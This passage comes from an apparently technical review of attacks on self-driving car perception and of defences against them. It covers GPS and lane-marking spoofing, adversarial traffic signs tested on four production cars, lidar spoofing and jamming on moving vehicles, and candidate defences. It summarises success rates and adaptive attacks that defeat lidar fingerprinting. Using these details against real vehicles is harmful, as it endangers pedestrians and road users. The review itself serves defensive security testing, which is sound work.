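Shen tested LD³ against both kinds of manipulation, with mixed results. In one test, Shen calculated that an attacker with perfect knowledge and control could move the car up to 0.7 metres without raising an alarm, about enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker could also exploit moments when the lane detector was wrong, the limit rose to 0.82–0.99 metres for an average error and 1.06–1.29 metres for a rare, large one. Shen considers the defence effective because these limits are below the 1.3 metres that the attack needs on local roads, but the car could still be partly in the next lane.

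The other test altered the lane markings instead of the satellite signal. The false markings triggered the alarm, and the car stopped in a traffic lane. While stopping, it deviated by only 0.08 metres on average and never touched a line. The defence therefore succeeded by the dissertation's measure, even though an attacker trying to strand the car would have achieved that goal.

### Do physical limits rule out adaptive attacks?

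Some researchers argue that an adaptive attack may be possible in theory but impractical on a road. According to *AD²*, evading its detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disturb. Shen makes a similar argument about attacking the satellite signal and the lane markings together. The attacker would have to place a pattern on the road in advance, but cannot predict where the localization system will become vulnerable. Only 15 of 1,813 starting points for the attack led to success on stretches without lane lines, where LD³ does not work.

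These arguments have some force, because a test that gives the attacker impossible powers could lead developers to reject a useful defence. But researchers once made a similar argument about sensor fusion, and FusionRipper and the altered traffic cone both showed that it was too optimistic. Testers can check a claimed physical limit by measuring what the equipment can do.

The calculation with a perfect attacker is a good place to start. If even that attacker can do little harm, the physical limits on real attackers hardly matter. If the harm is serious, the tester can add errors to the attacker's timing, aim or signal strength until the attack stops working, then compare that level of error with the error of real equipment. Shen did something similar for the original satellite attack, with 100 repeats at each level of spoofing error. For the *AD²* detector, the tester would design image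 distortions that avoid an alarm but still make the car drive badly, then check how closely a loudspeaker or transmitter could reproduce them.

The tester should also allow for repeated attempts by an attacker. Shen puts the probability of a large lane-detector error at 0.3%. At 20 measurements a second, a car would encounter one about every 17 seconds if the errors were independent. Their rarity therefore offers little protection, and the defence depends on the attacker being unable to predict them. A tester could check whether the errors are predictable by driving the same road several times. If the lane detector fails at the same worn marking each time, an attacker could learn where to attack.

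## Confirming results on full-size and production vehicles

Tests on a full-size vehicle run a defence with real sensors and brakes, and with a computer that must process data in real time. They can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as vibration that shifts a camera. Because each run is slow and potentially dangerous, vehicle tests are best for checking a few simulated results closely.

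How much a tester can learn depends on who controls the software. On a research vehicle, the team can install a defence, switch it off and record the output of every part of the driving stack. A production car's software is closed, so outsiders can show the car an altered sign and watch the dashboard, but they cannot add or remove defences. They can measure only the protection the car already has, and they may not be able to tell what provides it.

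### Thirty attack combinations on four production cars

Earlier tests of altered signs on production cars had covered one model each, with one attempt per attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models. They do not identify the four, by agreement with the manufacturers, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

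One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to test. They judged each function by the car's dashboard display. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or did not show the speed limit when the car passed the sign.

Since the cars' software was closed, the team designed the attacks on two publicly available detectors and tested whether they transferred to the cars. They used three published methods for hiding signs: RP2, SIB and FTE. Using each method with each detector gave six patterns for each type of sign, or 30 combinations across the five functions. The team ran each combination three times on the empty roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. Every function recognised the unaltered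 signs in all three runs.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that could recognise both kinds of sign. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

The earlier scores were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and its designers had fooled one unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. RP2 had a reported rate of only 18.9%, yet one of its patterns fooled the vulnerable car every time.

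The overall result is more reliable than the result for any one combination. A combination that failed in all three runs could still plausibly have a success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more attempts would probably not have changed the outcomes, but three runs are too few to show that. More runs would have been difficult because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per model, and the light changes during a longer session.

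The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That lower bound is too high because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, although the team tested only four cars and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

Three of the four cars had a feature that the research models lacked, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. The car stores a sign and its position until it passes that position, however long that takes. The trackers in open driving stacks usually drop an object within about three seconds. The team found the feature by parking each car, showing it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hiding the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, the three cars still responded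 as if it were there.

The cars display a new speed limit only once they pass the sign, because that is where the limit starts to apply, so they have to remember the sign until then. A stop sign likewise matters until the car reaches it. This memory makes signs harder to hide, though nothing in the study suggests that manufacturers added it for security.

Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register the sign. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch j. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed in every stretch, whereas one that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once:

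hidden sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an approach has five stretches and the attack has a 50% success rate in each, the attacker hides a real sign in 3% of approaches but creates a false one in 97%. A conventional score, averaged over frames, would be 50% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to printed stop signs they had filmed outdoors. The table compares the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign with the calculated success rate against a car that remembers signs. "Full knowledge" means the attacker designed the pattern for the detector under test, and "transferred" is the average over six other detectors.

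| Attack | Full knowledge, per frame | Full knowledge, with memory | Transferred, per frame | Transferred, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 scores so badly in the full-knowledge test because of a single distance range, between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames. Memory instead helps attacks that create false signs. The SIB version of this attack reached 87.6% with full knowledge and 64.2% when transferred.

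These results were calculated, not measured on cars, and the formula treats the stretches as independent although missed detections tend to cluster. The result also depends on speed, because a slower car has more chances to register the sign. If registering the sign takes one second and it is recognisable from 30 metres, the approach contains about 2 one-second stretches at 30 mph and 13 at 5 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each stretch would hide the sign in 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. Some of the attacks that failed on the parking roof might therefore work at normal speed.

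Memory cannot fully explain the results either. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory, and the one car without it resisted all six patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore describe memory as one potential factor. Maps are an unlikely explanation because no map would include temporary signs on a parking roof.

Simulated tests of defences should therefore run the driving stack both with and without this kind of memory. A defence against attacks that hide signs may need to make the sign detectable again only once, for up to a second, but a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach. If it cuts the attack's success rate to 10% in each of five stretches of the approach, the car still registers a false sign in 41% of approaches.

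### Protection inside newer lidars

Some lidars also have features that resist attacks although their makers added them for another reason, to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another. One is timing randomization, which varies the moment at which the lidar fires each pulse. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so an attacker who mistimes a false pulse by Δt misplaces the false point by

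cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light. An error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres. The other feature is pulse fingerprinting. The lidar sends pulses in a recognisable pattern, such as a pair with a particular gap, and rejects returns that do not match.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars and published counts of injected points for seven of them. Nearly all previous spoofing experiments had used one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

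| Lidar | Protection | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomization | 19,182 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomization | 3,203 |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomization | 321 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomization | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 |

The researchers could arrange the false points into a chosen shape, such as a car, only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c has neither protection, but it fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created a pair of points at the same distance. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can choose the shape, so a defence against them may solve a problem that affects the VLP-16 but few newer lidars.

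The number of false points is a poor measure of harm. On the Horizon, the false points were too scattered to form a convincing car, but they replaced the real ones, and the shape of the laboratory disappeared from the scan. Timing randomization can therefore stop an attacker from creating a false obstacle but still let them hide a real one. The low count for the OS1-32 may not be due to randomization alone, because this lidar uses a different wavelength from most of the others.

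Fingerprinting let some false points through because random pulses occasionally matched the expected gap. A more complex pattern would be harder to match but would need more laser energy, which eye-safety limits restrict.

### Spoofing a lidar on a moving car

Those measurements used stationary lidars. In earlier work on moving targets, the fastest target approached the attacker at only 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a car at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), with four drives at each. A person drove the car along a closed private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The team used roadside equipment to track the lidar on the car's roof and try to hide the pedestrian from it.

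The tests covered two newer lidars, the Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprinting. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack columns are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
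| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack on the Horizon was clearly effective, and speed did not weaken it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers while reacting, so a pedestrian who stayed hidden until the car was that close would be in serious danger.

The AT128 result is less clear. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the published 50% success rate at that distance is not evidence that the attack had any effect. Beyond 40 metres, the miss rates with and without the attack differ greatly.

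In stationary tests on the AT128 and the XT32, fingerprinting limited the older attack to removing at most about 20% of the points in the target area. The team then used knowledge of how each lidar scans to design an adaptive attack to get past fingerprinting, and it removed 96% to 100% of the points.

The team ran a closed-loop test on a self-driving development vehicle that used the Autoware driving stack. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the team hid the inflatable car from the lidar, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

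This vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, using the older VLP-32c, which has neither protection. The team tested high speed, a protected lidar and a complete driving stack, but never all three together. A production robotaxi with several kinds of sensor might respond differently.

Electromagnetic interference, like lasers, can disturb a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports tests of such an attack on a moving vehicle, kept below 10 km/h for safety. The attack hid a chosen object more than 80% of the time, but the attacker had to be within 4 metres. The vehicle carried a VLP-16, so the result does not show how well the attack would work on a newer lidar.

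### Defences that have run on a vehicle

LD³, Shen's lane-position check, is still the best-documented defence installed on a roughly full-size vehicle. It was tested at low speed in a car park without using the camera, so the next test would have to use the camera at road speed.

Some newer defences are fast enough to be candidates for use in a vehicle. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks that hide a parked vehicle from lidar by placing objects on or near it. The software examines any cluster of points ahead that the detector has not labelled, estimates the vehicle surface that could have produced it, deletes points that do not fit that surface, and runs the detector again.

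On recorded road data, this defence recovered 88% to 95% of the hidden vehicles, depending on the attack and the distance. Processing, including detection, took under 0.06 seconds per frame on a workstation. An earlier defence took two to three seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 to 53 metres. When the developers trained the software on random clusters instead of real attacks, it recovered 72% to 90%, which is encouraging for defending against new attacks. A vehicle test would need to check whether the software also mistakes billboards and bus shelters for cars.

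Jamming is harder to undo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that a jammed point cloud is almost random noise, with too little information left to recover the scene. The proposed method therefore uses the full waveform, the returning light signal before the lidar reduces it to points. Installing this method would probably require the lidar manufacturer's help.

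Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) protect localization instead. Their defence, in *D-SLAMSpoof*, compares the position calculated from lidar scans with the movement measured by inertial sensors. Most self-driving vehicles already have these sensors, so they would need no new hardware. They report that the defence detected spoofing accurately and reduced the resulting position error. Inertial estimates drift, so a long drive would be a useful test for false alarms.

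Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest a simpler defence. Jamming leaves a distinctive random pattern in the scan, so software should be able to recognise it and slow the car down. They did not test this on their vehicle. A follow-up article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), addresses detection as well as the attacks.

### Safety, law and disclosure

An altered sign on a public road could injure people outside the experiment, and tampering with traffic signs is illegal in many places. The teams that tested signs and lasers worked on private or closed sites. Wang and colleagues also kept their signs out of sight of public roads. In the lidar tests, anyone who might be exposed to the laser wore protective goggles.

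Because of these precautions, neither test shows how a car would behave in an emergency at normal speed. The parking roof had a speed limit of 5 mph, and the lidar team kept the crash test to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

Researchers usually report a flaw to the manufacturer before they publish it, to give the company time to respond. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. The lidar team contacted companies that develop Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles with lidar. Reporting protects the public, but when a paper does not name the vulnerable car, its owner cannot identify it, and other researchers cannot easily check whether a software update has fixed the problem.

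Companies may also have protections that outsiders don't know about. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. A successful attack on an open driving stack is therefore a reason to test a robotaxi, but it does not prove that the robotaxi is vulnerable.

Regulators can obtain more information than the public. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the approval authority or its technical service tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures on a vehicle. At least once a year, the manufacturer must then report to the authority or technical service on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to publish these reports. A buyer can therefore learn from an approval that an authority accepted the evidence, but not how often the car misses an altered stop sign. In the United States,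 manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

### Choosing which results to repeat on a vehicle

A simulated study may produce thousands of results, of which a team can repeat only a few on a track. A sensible order of work is to remove the results that cheaper tests can settle:

1. Repeat the simulation with sign memory, a map and the vehicle's actual tracker settings. Drop any scenario in which the car copes equally well without the defence.
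2. Test the attack on the actual camera or lidar while it is stationary. If the sensor already blocks the attack, the defence needs a different test.
3. Run the defence during ordinary drives without letting it control the car, and count its alarms.
4. Connect the real vehicle to simulated traffic. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that links the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles for this purpose and includes ten physical attacks.
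5. Take the remaining scenarios to a closed track, starting at low speed with soft obstacles.

One track scenario should be the case in which the defence helped most in simulation, since a failure there would undermine the main claim. Another should be near the point where the simulated result changes from a stop to a collision, because small simulator errors matter most there. A third should use an attack designed to get past the defence. The team should run each scenario with and without the attack, both with the defence on and with it off. If time is short, dropping a scenario is better than dropping the runs without an attack.
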